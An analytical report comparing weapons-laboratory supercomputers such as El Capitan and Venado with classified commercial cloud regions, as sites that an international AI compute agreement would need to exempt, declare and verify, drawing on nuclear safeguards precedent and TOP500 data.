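Livermore uses nearly identical hardware for classified and unclassified work. Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* describes Tuolumne, which does unclassified work in the same data centre as El Capitan. Tuolumne is similar in design to El Capitan and a tenth of the size. That implies it has about 4,500 of the same AMD chips, which would give it more AI capacity than Venado.

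A visitor could tell El Capitan from Tuolumne by size, but nothing in the hardware would show which one simulates nuclear weapons. Separate networks, locked doors and rules about who may log in keep the two apart. Their designs are so similar that parts from one would probably work in the other. Staff could move a few boards without much trouble, but doubling Tuolumne would require a tenth of El Capitan's hardware, and the weapons scientists who use El Capitan would object.

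The hardware also differs little from what commercial developers buy. At El Capitan's dedication, the head of AMD, Lisa Su, said that AI systems use "basically the same building blocks" in a different configuration. An agreement would therefore have to name particular exempt machines, rather than define them by hardware type, and specify what happens when one changes networks.

### The networks that join the laboratories

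A fence around a machine room does little to control which jobs run there, because people send jobs over networks. According to the Albuquerque Journal, OpenAI said that up to 15,000 scientists would have access to Venado and OpenAI's o-series models. Most of them may only send questions to the model, which takes little computing, but many people would still have some use of an exempt machine.

The weapons complex also includes factories, such as Pantex in Texas and Y-12 in Tennessee, that make parts for the weapons the laboratories design. The Enterprise Secure Network connects NNSA's sites for classified work. NNSA has added a central computing environment to it, called the ESN Hub, with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory as its primary data centre. The Hub lets designers and manufacturers work on the same virtual design and revise it more quickly. Livermore describes moving older functions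 of the network into the Hub in an advertisement for a deputy leader of the programme.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's new access tool, Wormhole, started on the unclassified side. The lab keeps its unclassified supercomputers in an enclave apart from its office network. When it set up the enclave, it planned to put most of the machines in a Collaboration Zone and some smaller ones, for fewer users, in a Restricted Zone. Keeping the machines separate protects them but makes them awkward for a program elsewhere to use.

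Wormhole gives a program on Livermore's machines a stable web address. When a request arrives, Wormhole checks the sender's identity, adds the credentials the program expects and passes the request across the network boundary. *LC Wormhole* (Consolati, 2025) suggests, among other uses, running a large language model on Livermore's computers and reaching it from outside with a token. The token, a digital pass valid for 45 days, lets software send requests without a person logging in each time.

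| Tool | Networks it serves | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ESN Hub | Classified only, across NNSA's sites | Launched |
| Wormhole, early access | Unclassified Collaboration Zone | Current stage as of July 2026 |
| Wormhole, limited release | Collaboration Zone and Restricted Zone, both unclassified | Planned |
| Wormhole, general release | Both unclassified zones and the classified computing facility | Planned |

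Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has also made Wormhole open source so that outside developers can help improve it. Its early users include people working on the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme to speed up science with AI.

Livermore has not described any connection across the air gap, although the name suggests one. Consolati mentions "cross-domain workflows", a phrase that security engineers often use for transfers between classification levels, but his examples connect the unclassified supercomputers with other unclassified systems. A classified version would presumably connect classified systems with each other in the same way.

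That would still be a large change. Westlund shows Wormhole linking Livermore's supercomputers with the laboratory's office network, other nuclear weapons sites, cloud providers and the network that controls machines for making and checking parts. Wormhole also accepts digital identities from the ESN Hub. Once Wormhole reaches the classified side, an engineer at a factory in another state could probably log in through the Hub and use a program running at Livermore.

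These connections make the fenced area larger but don't open it to the public, since everyone who could send a job over the classified network would still need a clearance and a reason for access. But exempting El Capitan would then mean exempting work from many sites, some of it sent by automated software. To know whose job the machine was running, the laboratory would have to trace a token back to the person who created it.

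### Whether separate regions make a cloud just as secure

Heise online describes Amazon's government regions as "physically and logically separated from the commercial AWS cloud". Physical separation means the regions have their own equipment, and logical separation means software and accounts on one side give no access to the other. A customer of Amazon's public cloud therefore cannot start a server in the Secret region. By this measure, Amazon's regions may be better fenced off than Livermore's supercomputers, since El Capitan and Tuolumne share a data centre.

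However, Amazon built that separation to protect data, and it does not limit where the company sends new chips. Amazon's commercial business already uses the kinds of chip planned for its government regions, so the company could decide internally, without a public tender, to send a shipment to a classified region instead of a public one. By contrast, the public knew of Mission and Vision two to three years before their planned full deployment. Each region's share of Amazon's planned capacity is unpublished, and the company could change it without telling anyone outside the government. A small share would be enough to match El Capitan.

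There is no public evidence that Amazon has moved capacity between its commercial and classified businesses, so this argument is about what the company could do. Its ability to add servers to a classified region would be limited by the need for space in an approved building, electricity and cleared staff to maintain them. Returning equipment that has handled secrets to public service is harder, because staff normally have to wipe or destroy every part that stores data. Chips can therefore enter a classified region more easily than they can leave it. Entry is also the bigger problem for an agreement, because each chip that enters is no longer subject to the limits on ordinary data centres.

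A laboratory also depends on commercial suppliers. Hewlett Packard Enterprise sells machines to AI developers as well as to Los Alamos, and its chief executive, Antonio Neri, told reporters that what it learned from El Capitan would directly benefit its AI business. But once the company has delivered a machine, it cannot reassign the chips to another customer. A cloud company can, because it owns and runs the chips it orders for a cloud region.

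The same concentration of roles makes it harder to control which jobs run in a classified commercial cloud. Amazon and Google sell classified cloud services and also develop their own models. If an agreement limited training in ordinary data centres, such a company would have a motive to use spare capacity in an exempt region. It would not need a customer's permission to use chips that no customer was renting.

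A classified commercial cloud would be an awkward place for a company to cheat. The training data would have to cross the air gap, although ten trillion tokens of text take up only about 40 terabytes, which fit on a few large drives. The engineers would need clearances and would have to keep the work secret. The company would also risk losing its DISA authorisation and therefore its classified military business. These deterrents are strong if the government wants the agreement to work. But if the government itself wants a larger model than the agreement allows, it could contract the company to train one, and nobody at the site would have a reason to object.

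### Weapons data in a commercial cloud

The two arrangements have begun to overlap. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced the first cloud environment authorised to process Secret Restricted Data across the whole weapons complex, which it set up with Amazon. NNSA intends the environment to connect laboratories, factories and other sites, and to support simulation, data analysis and the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission.

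NNSA's announcement doesn't make clear whether this environment uses Amazon's existing Secret region or separate equipment, and it doesn't give the number of chips. Even so, a weapons laboratory can now get some of its classified computing from Amazon without ordering a new machine. NNSA also runs its own cloud service, the Secret Cloud Network, which provides shared email and other office tools to everyone on the classified network. Sandia National Laboratories leads its design and operation.

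Negotiators could no longer separate government-owned supercomputers from commercial clouds by which agency they serve. If they exempted all computing for nuclear weapons, the exemption would cover part of Amazon's cloud. Exempting only government-owned machines would leave some weapons data on computers that inspectors had a right to see. Sites financed jointly by a company and the government would raise the same problem.

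The laboratory's advantage therefore applies to particular machines, such as Venado and El Capitan, and an agreement would be safer if it exempted those machines by name rather than "the laboratories". The United States could still rent more computing for weapons work, but that capacity would need its own exemption.

### Distinguishability and integration

A theory of arms control helps explain why ownership and shared use matter so much. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Almost all also had civilian uses, but states agreed to limit only some of them. Vaynman and Volpe trace much of the difference to two variables.

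Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on whether the two look different, whether states develop and deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, the parties need closer monitoring to detect a violation.

Integration is how widely and deeply armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. When it is high, an inspector who comes to check one thing is likely to learn about others, so the host has more to lose from a visit. The variables combine as follows:

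| | Military and civilian uses easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Low integration | Best prospects for an agreement, as with long-range ballistic missiles | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them, as with nuclear technology |
| High integration | States limit inspections but need fewer of them, as with aircraft and warships | "Dead zone": states need inspections they can't tolerate, as with drones and cyber weapons |

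States failed to reach agreements on almost every technology in the dead zone. Politics also affects the outcome, and Vaynman and Volpe don't claim that technology alone decides it. They classify technologies rather than sites, so their variables need some adapting to fit two ways of housing the same chips.

Both arrangements have low distinguishability if one looks only at the chips. Tuolumne is an example among the laboratories, and Amazon uses the same hardware for public and secret customers. How a state deploys a technology can make up for this. In Vaynman and Volpe's example from the 1970s, the superpowers launched liquid-fuelled rockets into space from above-ground centres but kept them as missiles in underground silos, so an observer could tell the two uses apart by the site even though the technology was the same. A named supercomputer in a known room, on a classified network, has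 some of the same advantage.

The two kinds of site differ most in how quickly they can change use. El Capitan began classified production about six months after its move. In a cloud region, a military user can give up servers and a civilian agency can rent them minutes later. A laboratory supercomputer is therefore somewhat easier to distinguish than a cloud region, though still much harder than a missile silo.

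The laboratories also do better on integration, though less clearly. Vaynman and Volpe treat nuclear technology as a niche because states tend to keep it apart from their other forces, which creates "natural firebreaks". El Capitan's work on the stockpile is isolated in much the same way. An inspector there might learn something extremely damaging about warheads, but probably little about drones or spy satellites. Venado is also used for research on biological threats, so it is less isolated. As the ESN Hub and NNSA's cloud connect more sites and kinds of work, inspecting one system could reveal more about the others.

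A classified cloud region has the opposite pattern. Its customers are varied, so records of how busy the chips were could expose several organisations at once. An inspector might also learn how Amazon designs and runs its data centres, which is valuable to competitors. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies Vaynman and Volpe's ideas to AI and notes that one cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. That fits a cloud company's business much better than it fits Venado since its move.

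On these two variables, a cloud region belongs in the dead zone. A laboratory machine fits better with nuclear technology, where states have sometimes accepted intrusive inspections, but it is close to the dead zone because the secrets at stake are so sensitive.

### How each crossing compares

Chips are clearly easier to fence off at the laboratories. The laboratories have few large machines, each stays in one place for years, and new ones are normally announced publicly first. The main danger is that a laboratory will move a whole civilian machine to classified use, as Los Alamos did with Venado. An agreement could require notice before any such move and count the machine against a cap from the day of the move. To offer something comparable, a cloud company would have to set aside particular halls for exempt work and report each delivery to those halls.

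Government-owned supercomputers are only slightly better at keeping model weights inside. An air gap at either kind of site would not stop a trusted employee from carrying weights out on a drive, and a frontier model is easy to carry, since o3 arrived in briefcases. Both kinds of site have a strong reason to keep in any model trained on secret data, because no reviewer could read through billions of numbers and certify that they contained no secrets. The risk is greater for a model trained on exempt chips with only public data, since it would contain no secrets to justify keeping it inside. A cloud company that also sells models would want to take such a model out for commercial use. A weapons laboratory has no similar business, and OpenAI would need the laboratory's cooperation to get a file off Venado.

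Large jobs are easier to control at a laboratory than in a classified cloud. A training run on the scale of Grok 4's would occupy all of El Capitan for about a year, leaving weapons scientists unable to run their simulations during that time. The people who work there would notice, though they might be under orders not to talk about it. A small job, such as fine-tuning a model for a few hours, could easily go unnoticed among the work of thousands of users. In a cloud region, customers might not notice even a large job, because each sees only the servers it rents and the company controls the rest.

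Neither arrangement can fence off results well. The parties to an agreement might want to stop a powerful exempt model from writing training data for models outside the site, since developers can improve a weaker model by training it on a stronger one's answers. At the speed estimated earlier for a trillion-parameter model, Venado could write a billion tokens in a little over two hours. A security officer reading 250 words a minute would need about 25 working years to check them, so honest review would stop a transfer of that size at either site unless software did the reviewing. But a better training method might fit on one page, and a scientist or engineer could simply remember it. OpenAI, which trains models commercially, has staff with security clearances who work with the laboratories and others who work with the Department of War.

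## Which is easier to declare?

A weapons laboratory's supercomputer is much easier to declare than a classified cloud region. Public sources already contain nearly everything a declaration of El Capitan would need, including its electricity use. For Amazon's Top Secret regions, they show who owns them and what kind of work runs there, but not how many chips they contain. However, the laboratories publish partly by choice, and the closest legal precedent would leave both kinds of site off the list.

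### A one-page declaration

The table shows a model declaration filled in with public information about two laboratory machines and one of Amazon's Top Secret regions. A line is marked "Blank" if the laboratories' reports, AWS's descriptions and the press coverage of Amazon's plans do not contain the information needed to fill it in.

| Line | El Capitan | Venado | An Amazon Top Secret region |
|---|---|---|---|
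| Location | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, California | Los Alamos National Laboratory, New Mexico | Blank |
| Owner | US government (NNSA) | US government (NNSA) | Amazon |
| Operator | Lawrence Livermore National Security, a contractor | Triad National Security, a contractor | Amazon, with cleared US citizens |
| Type of AI chip | AMD MI300A | Nvidia Grace Hopper | Blank for chips in use; Trainium and Nvidia chips in the expansion plan |
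| Number of AI chips | About 45,000 | 2,560 | Blank |
| Power | 29.7 megawatts during its ranking test | Blank | Blank |
| Network | Classified since March 2025 | Classified since 2025 | Air-gapped, for work up to Top Secret |
| Purpose | Maintaining the nuclear stockpile | National security research, including plutonium ageing | Whatever its customers run |
| Models held | Blank | OpenAI's o3 | Blank for models in use; Claude and Nova in the expansion plan |

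Public sources imply different chip counts even for El Capitan. The figure of 45,000 comes from the number of cores used in the ranking's main test. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists fewer cores for the mixed-precision test, which implies only 43,808 chips. Lockwood's page of technical notes, *El Capitan*, lists 11,136 nodes with four chips each, or 44,544 chips. The highest and lowest figures differ by almost 1,200 chips, nearly half as many as Venado has. A test may not use every chip in the machine, so a declaration would have to state how many the laboratory had installed, including spares.

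Venado's missing power figure matters less, because the number of its GPU superchips is public and together they draw less than 2.6 megawatts. Models are harder to declare at any of these sites, because the operator can add or replace one without changing anything else on the form.

Amazon's one large figure, the planned 1.3 gigawatts, cannot be entered on the form because it covers several regions. MeriTalk reports that Amazon also did not specify locations or a detailed construction schedule. A party trying to work out the size of one Top Secret region could conclude only that its expansion would be between zero and 1.3 gigawatts.

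### Why the laboratories publish more

The laboratories spend public money on a few very large purchases. NNSA has to justify them to Congress each year, and bidders need to know what it wants to buy. The programme that paid for El Capitan also required a written record that the machine was ready, and the laboratory made that record public. LeGendre and Bertsch give the dates of delivery, acceptance and the move to the classified side, and chart the number of jobs by size, but the chart ends on 16 March 2025, the month of the move. The laboratory's secrecy mainly covers the machine's calculations rather than the machine itself.

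The TOP500 ranking gives the laboratories another reason to publish. A high place helps them recruit staff and defend their budgets, and it helps the manufacturer sell similar machines. Livermore has to run a standard test and report the result to be ranked.

Cloud companies gain less from publishing such details. If Amazon published the number and type of chips in each region, competitors could estimate its costs and suppliers could see how much it depended on them. Microsoft submitted one of its cloud machines, Eagle, to the ranking, but the entry gives its location only as "Microsoft Azure, United States". It is also the only entry in the June 2026 top ten without a power figure. Commercial ownership doesn't fully explain the missing figure, since the Italian energy company Eni reported the power of both its machines in the same top ten.

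Government agencies that use classified commercial clouds have their own reasons for secrecy. Most details of American intelligence spending are classified. An agency may also fear that a cloud region's address would help an attacker, or that its capacity would show how much data the agency can analyse. These fears are reasonable, but they also apply to El Capitan, whose address and capacity are public. The United States could therefore probably disclose more about its classified cloud regions than it does now.

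The TOP500 ranking is also becoming less useful as a substitute for a declaration. Its November 2026 list had only 27 new machines, the fewest ever. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), TOP500 attributes this partly to large cloud companies buying up scarce components. Five American companies owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, much of it in sites that never appear on the list.

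### The American list of nuclear facilities

The closest precedent for a formal declaration is the list of civilian nuclear sites that the United States has given the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) since 1980 under a voluntary agreement. The IAEA applies "safeguards", or checks that states are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. With few exceptions, it may not share what it learns through the agreement, even with other states, although the United States publishes part of the list itself.

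The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons. During negotiations in 1967, Japan and several European states objected that inspections would interfere with their nuclear industries and expose trade secrets, while American firms would face neither problem. President Johnson replied that the United States would accept safeguards too, except on activities "with direct national security significance". The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency* says this offer and a similar British one helped bring the main industrial countries into the treaty.

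Under the agreement, the United States alone decides which facilities are eligible and can add or remove them as it sees fit, while the IAEA chooses from the list. The first list had more than 200 facilities, from which the IAEA initially selected two commercial reactors and one fuel plant. Inspecting every facility that the United States and Britain had offered would have required doubling the IAEA's safeguards budget. By December 2020, the list had included more than 250 facilities licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors. The IAEA had inspected only twelve of them, according to the NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2020).

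In the 1990s the IAEA learned that Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear weapons programme, and states responded with a stricter model agreement, the Additional Protocol. The American version, which entered into force on 6 January 2009, extends beyond nuclear material to areas such as research, the manufacture of certain equipment and the use of buildings at nuclear sites, but it keeps the exclusion for national security. The State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), an official analysis sent to the Senate, says that the United States has "sole discretion" over when to use the exclusion, that it will have undeclared nuclear material and activities, and that the IAEA "knows and accepts" this.

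The draft of the first declaration under the Protocol ran to 266 pages. The White House's *The List of Sites, Locations, Facilities, and Activities* (2009) includes ordinary work, such as Westinghouse engineers in Pennsylvania finishing the control systems for a reactor. Each entry gives an address, a description of the work and usually its start and end dates. GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, says the draft also described nuclear activities at the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories, though only civilian ones. The draft even gave the building and vault numbers for highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 weapons factory.

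Congress had barred from the declaration any classified information, any Restricted Data, and any information of direct national security significance about sites linked to the defence or energy departments. The Department of Defense's *Application of the National Security Exclusion* (2008) went further and told officials not to declare any of the department's activities under the Protocol. They also had to exclude other organisations' facilities if inspecting those could give the IAEA access to a nearby defence site. If officials lacked the information to judge a facility, they had to exclude it until they had enough. The department has since replaced this instruction.

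American agencies made all of these decisions, and no foreign government or IAEA official could overrule an exclusion. Each agency could invoke the exclusion to protect its own activities, and the president certified that every agency with a security interest in a listed site had examined its entry. Congress received the list 60 days before the IAEA did.

The draft was supposed to stay confidential, but in May 2009 the Government Printing Office put it on the internet by mistake. Officials told GAO that the release did not appear to have damaged national security, because several agencies had already removed anything that would. But they also said the document was sensitive because it collected so much information in one place, even though most of that information was already public. IPFM's *List of U.S. nuclear facilities declared to the IAEA under Additional Protocol* (2017) notes that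 the other nuclear powers have not published their declarations. A cloud company could reasonably worry about a similar leak, especially if its declaration listed every classified region together.

### What the nuclear rules would do to an AI agreement

If negotiators copied the nuclear rules, the United States could declare Tuolumne, Livermore's unclassified machine, and leave out El Capitan, which is in the same data centre, along with Venado and the Top Secret cloud regions. El Capitan's size and power are public, but the government could still exclude it because of the work it does. The nuclear rules are therefore a precedent for listing the sites that are not exempt, and an AI agreement would also need a list of the exempt sites.

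Other countries could tolerate such omissions because the nuclear agreement does not limit what the United States does with its own nuclear material. The United States can even move material from a listed facility to an unlisted one. The agreement's main purpose was to show Germany, Japan and others that American companies would face the same inspections as theirs. An AI agreement meant to cap American compute could not work if the United States could move chips to a site it had never declared.

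Some parts of the nuclear system would still be useful. It lets a site be partly declared, as when Los Alamos listed its civilian nuclear work but not its weapons work. In 1993 President Clinton also announced that the United States would place nuclear material it no longer needed for defence under safeguards, and this material included some of the uranium at Y-12. Negotiators could ask for a similarly narrow declaration at an exempt computing site, for example one that gives the number of chips but not the programs running on them. El Capitan would be an easy place to start, because the United States has already published a close approximation of its chip count.

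### Who would declare a cloud region

NNSA could fill in every line of a declaration for El Capitan, because the government owns the machine and a government contractor runs it. No single organisation is likely to have all the information for a shared cloud region. Amazon knows how many chips it has installed, but each agency knows best what it uses them for. The United States would have to combine their answers and take responsibility for the result.

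Nuclear declarations already work this way. The NRC's *Additional Protocol* explains that private as well as public organisations must report certain activities so that the government can declare them. The Department of Commerce runs the reporting system. The NRC says nuclear licence holders fill in paper forms, which they can send by post, courier or fax.

Companies that do secret military work also have a procedure to follow. Under DFARS, the Pentagon's purchasing rules, a contractor that has to report nuclear activities notifies the official in charge of its military programme, who either assesses whether and how inspectors could visit or makes a written case for excluding the site. Negotiators could copy this procedure almost unchanged for a data centre that served only the Army.

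A cloud region with many customers is harder to declare than a site like Los Alamos. Under the nuclear rules, each agency decides when to protect its own activities. If the same rules applied to a cloud region, one intelligence agency with a small share of the servers could keep the entire region off the list, including any civilian department's work there. At Los Alamos, the Department of Energy would make most of the decision.

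The agreement could avoid this by having Amazon report the total number of chips in each region, regardless of who rents them. Outsiders could learn little about any one customer from a total covering dozens of them, and arguably less than they can learn about the weapons programme from El Capitan's total. But the government would be vouching for a figure that only Amazon could calculate, so it would need the right to audit the company's records and a contract requiring Amazon to report changes.

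### A number that keeps changing

Nuclear declarations can be slow because reactors don't move. The draft US declaration sent to Congress in May 2009 described the situation on 3 November 2008, so the information was eight months old when the IAEA received the final version in July 2009. The list of eligible civilian facilities also changes slowly. The NRC recorded no change to its part of the list in three of the years from 2007 to 2018, and in December 2020 the update for 2019 was still awaiting approval.

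A delay of eight months would hardly matter for Venado, which has had the same published number of GPU superchips since 2024, but it could make a cloud declaration useless. If Amazon put a tenth of its planned 1.3 gigawatts into one Top Secret region, in equal monthly steps over two years, the region would gain about 3,900 H100-equivalents a month at 1.4 kilowatts each, or one and a half times Venado's capacity. Within a year it would have gained slightly more than El Capitan's entire capacity, so an annual declaration that was accurate when Amazon prepared it could be short by that much when the next one was due.

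This calculation covers only the chips Amazon installs. Customers also rent and release servers from hour to hour, so a declaration limited to exempt military work could be out of date within hours. The United States could make the declaration more stable by listing every chip in a region as exempt, whoever was using it. But it would then use some of its allowance on civilian work, and other countries would have to accept a larger exemption.

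Declaring the electrical capacity of each building would also help, because a company can't quickly add a large power supply. It would set a rough upper limit on the computing power inside, but that limit would rise as equipment became more efficient. A hall with 62 megawatts for computing hardware could hold about 49,000 H100-equivalents if its equipment were as efficient as New Carlisle's, and about 74,000 with equipment like that in Colossus 2. Amazon could therefore increase a region's computing capacity by half just by replacing its chips.

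The most practical solution is probably for the United States to declare a maximum number of chips for each region and notify the other parties before Amazon exceeds it. The United States already notifies the IAEA whenever it adds a facility to the nuclear list or removes one. The declaration would stay accurate as Amazon added chips up to the maximum, but the other parties would learn little from a very high maximum. This arrangement is less necessary for a laboratory machine, since the United States could declare a fixed number of chips and amend it when the laboratory bought, retired or upgraded a machine.

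### When a state stops publishing

China's record in the TOP500 shows that voluntary disclosure can end quickly. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* reports that China stopped submitting its fastest machines around 2021, after the United States put trade restrictions on some Chinese supercomputing organisations. At least two fast machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, appeared in scientific papers but never on the list. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the ranking, said Chinese researchers had told him they were not permitted to submit. Tech Wire Asia (2026) describes a shorter absence of three years. Both accounts could be right if China first withheld its fastest machines and later stopped submitting altogether.

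China entered LineShine in the TOP500 list in June 2026, and it went straight to first place. Tom's Hardware suggests that disclosure had become less risky because the machine uses only Chinese chips, so the United States could not retaliate by cutting off the supply. That may be right, but it is an inference about China's motives. TOP500 (2026) received no other large new Chinese machine for the November list. Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026) counts 18 Chinese systems on the list and 163 American ones, but these figures don't measure how much computing China has.

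Published figures for LineShine's size conflict. Tom's Hardware gives it 20,480 nodes with two processors each, or 40,960 processors, but the core count in the ranking implies 45,360 processors at 304 cores each. LineShine would also be difficult to enter on the model form because it has no GPUs. A declaration that counted only GPUs would list zero AI chips for it, although it came fourth in the mixed-precision test. The form would need to define an AI chip by its speed at low precision.

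The lines for owner and operator would be harder to fill in. LineShine is at a national supercomputing centre, but TOP500 lists a company, Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, as its builder. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) says one of the university's professors led the team that developed it, and Tom's Hardware mentions reports that the work received no public funding. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) reports that another Chinese machine on the November list is part of the cloud business of state-owned China Telecom.

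An exemption for "government-owned supercomputers" would be much clearer in the United States than in China. China could count a state-owned company's cloud as a government machine when it wanted an exemption, and as a commercial one when it wanted to avoid declaring it. An agreement that required each party to declare every site with enough AI chips, whoever owned it, would make this harder.

The United States could also become less open. The number of chips in Mission and Vision is still unpublished, and Los Alamos doesn't have to submit either machine to the ranking. An agreement that relied on the laboratories' press releases could lose its best source of information just when a machine became large enough to worry other countries, so the agreement itself would have to require declarations.

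### How many small military machines there are

A low threshold would create a different problem, because the United States would have to declare many small sites. In July 2026 the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, opened a machine with 72 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Military Times calls it the Pentagon's most powerful supercomputer but doesn't say by what measure. Students and staff will use it for tasks such as training models, planning military supplies and forecasting local weather.

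Each of these GPUs is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, so the machine is equivalent to roughly 180 H100s. That is 7 per cent of Venado's capacity, but about 11 times the 16-chip ceiling in the strictest draft treaty. At 35 per cent of peak speed, the machine could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the size at which the draft's ban begins, in about six months. A threshold of thousands of chips would not cover the machine.

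Filling in the form for this machine would be easy, since the school has made the machine's location, chips, network and purpose public. It would be harder to make sure the national list included every similar machine. The school received this one through a research agreement with Nvidia and runs it on the existing power and water supply. A military college or a research office on a base could install something similar without new construction or a large item in the budget, so even the Pentagon might not have a complete list.

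Civilian computing gives some idea of how many machines would exceed the draft's ceiling of 16 chips. KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse, was only 446th on the June 2026 TOP500 list, but its core count implies 64 Grace Hopper superchips, four times the ceiling. In November, 291 of the 500 machines used GPUs or similar accelerators. The United States would have to search for small machines across its armed forces as well as declare the few large ones at its laboratories. It could report a combined total for the smaller military machines instead of a page for each, but the other parties would then have no addresses to check the figure against.

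## Which is easier to verify?

The other parties to an agreement can verify the size of a weapons laboratory's supercomputer more easily than the size of a classified cloud region. They can learn almost nothing from outside about what either one computes. To find out, they would have to go inside, and a weapons laboratory is among the places a state is least likely to let them enter.

To confirm that an exempt site is no larger than declared, inspectors have to count its chips or measure something that limits their number, such as its electricity. They have to learn something about the programs it runs to confirm that the owner uses it only as the agreement allows. Harack and colleagues expect a state's own surveillance to reveal the broad features of another state's activity, such as its investment in chips and power, but not the details of its computations.

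Red Storm, a former supercomputer at Sandia, was publicly known, but some of its work was secret. Scientists used it openly for climate models. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Red Storm supercomputer exits world stage*, it also had a military role that stayed classified for several years, until the Department of Defense released the information. Other jobs were still secret when the laboratory retired the machine.

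*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check a data centre and a way to evade each. The table combines its assessments with those in two other studies.

| Method | Reveals size? | Reveals use? | Stated feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Roughly | No | Usable now, but only as a supplement (Baker and colleagues) |
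| Measuring electricity | Roughly | Very little | Coarse, so perhaps only for large violations (Wasil and colleagues) |
| Inspectors counting chips | Yes | No | Possible immediately, given entry (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) |
| Chips that report their location | Yes | No | Needs chips that are harder to tamper with (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) |
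| Re-running samples of declared work | No | Yes | Needs more research and a computer both sides trust (Baker and colleagues) |
| Limiting the links between chips | No | Partly | Needs entry and minor changes to existing technology (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Possibly | Possibly | Needs little preparation, but of unclear effectiveness (Baker and colleagues) |

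### Satellites and electricity

Satellites can find a data centre by spotting its cooling equipment or by detecting its heat in infrared. Wasil and colleagues point out that an owner could hide a data centre by putting it underground or pumping the heat into a lake. The parties could make hiding one riskier by promising not to interfere with each other's surveillance, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in START. The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are.

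The locations of Venado and El Capitan are public, so analysts would mainly use satellites to watch for new buildings and cooling equipment around them. Satellites would help less with a cloud region, because classified and ordinary data halls need the same kinds of chillers and generators. An analyst could measure a whole Amazon campus quite well and still not know how much of it was exempt.

An analyst can roughly count the chips in a building by estimating the power going in, subtracting the power used for cooling, and dividing by the power each chip needs. Suppose the result could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the margin Epoch AI expects for most of its power estimates. Even if the analyst's central estimate for El Capitan were the correct 45,000 chips, the range would be 32,000 to 63,000. For a cloud region with a tenth of Amazon's planned government capacity, or about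 93,000 H100-equivalents, the range would be 66,000 to 130,000, a spread larger than all of El Capitan.

A meter outside the Livermore site would also combine the power use of several machines. Besides El Capitan, the laboratory has Tuolumne, Lynx and the ESN Hub's computers, as well as the National Ignition Facility, where scientists study materials under extreme conditions (LLNL, 2026). Inspectors would need a meter on El Capitan's own supply, so they would have to go at least as far as the building.

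Someone would need to keep watching even that meter after a machine shut down, because a laboratory could fill the old machine's space with AI chips without any change in the electricity going to the site. Livermore's previous large machine, Sierra, drew 11 megawatts. The same supply could run about 7,900 H100-equivalents at 1.4 kilowatts each, three times as many as Venado has.

Public speed tests do not solve the problem either. El Capitan's TOP500 score, which LLNL publicised in November 2025, proves that the machine is at least that fast, but the laboratory could still have other chips.

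### Counting chips on their way in

A more reliable method is to follow the chips. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of random samples of AI chips from the factory to their destruction, with inspections, cameras and identification numbers that are hard to fake. For an exempt site, the account would be:

chips on site = chips at the first count + chips delivered − chips removed

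Inspectors would also have to track the chips that supposedly went elsewhere. Otherwise, a state could declare every official delivery to the site but fill an extra room there with undeclared chips bought through another company.

A laboratory's chips are fairly simple to count. A machine such as Mission will arrive in a few large deliveries from Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Inspectors could count the chips at the company's factory, seal the cabinets and check the seals when the cabinets reached Los Alamos. They could look closely because the machine would not yet hold any secrets. Venado and El Capitan are harder because they are already running on classified networks. Inspectors would have to reconstruct the first count from the builders' records or visit the machine rooms.

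Deliveries to a cloud region would not stop, and about 3,900 H100-equivalents would arrive each month at the rate calculated earlier. Amazon could redirect a shipment to or from its public business after the count, so inspectors would have to follow each one to the door of a particular hall. Amazon's stock records would help, but a government that wanted to cheat could order the company to falsify them.

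Chips that report their own location could replace these visits only at sites with an outside connection. Each chip would exchange messages with servers around the world, and the time the messages took would put an upper limit on its distance from each server. An air gap blocks these messages, so the host would have to either open an outside connection, which the air gap is meant to prevent, or let inspectors run the test inside.

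### Counting chips on their way out

In October 2025, Livermore shut down Sierra, which had run classified nuclear simulations for about seven years. Gonsiorowski (2025), in *LC User Meeting*, told the laboratory's users on 14 October that Sierra and two smaller machines, Lassen and RZAnsel, had retired. According to SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating*, which relies on reporting by WIRED, staff removed the lithium-ion batteries by hand, shredded the system boards and processors, and ground the flash memory into powder.

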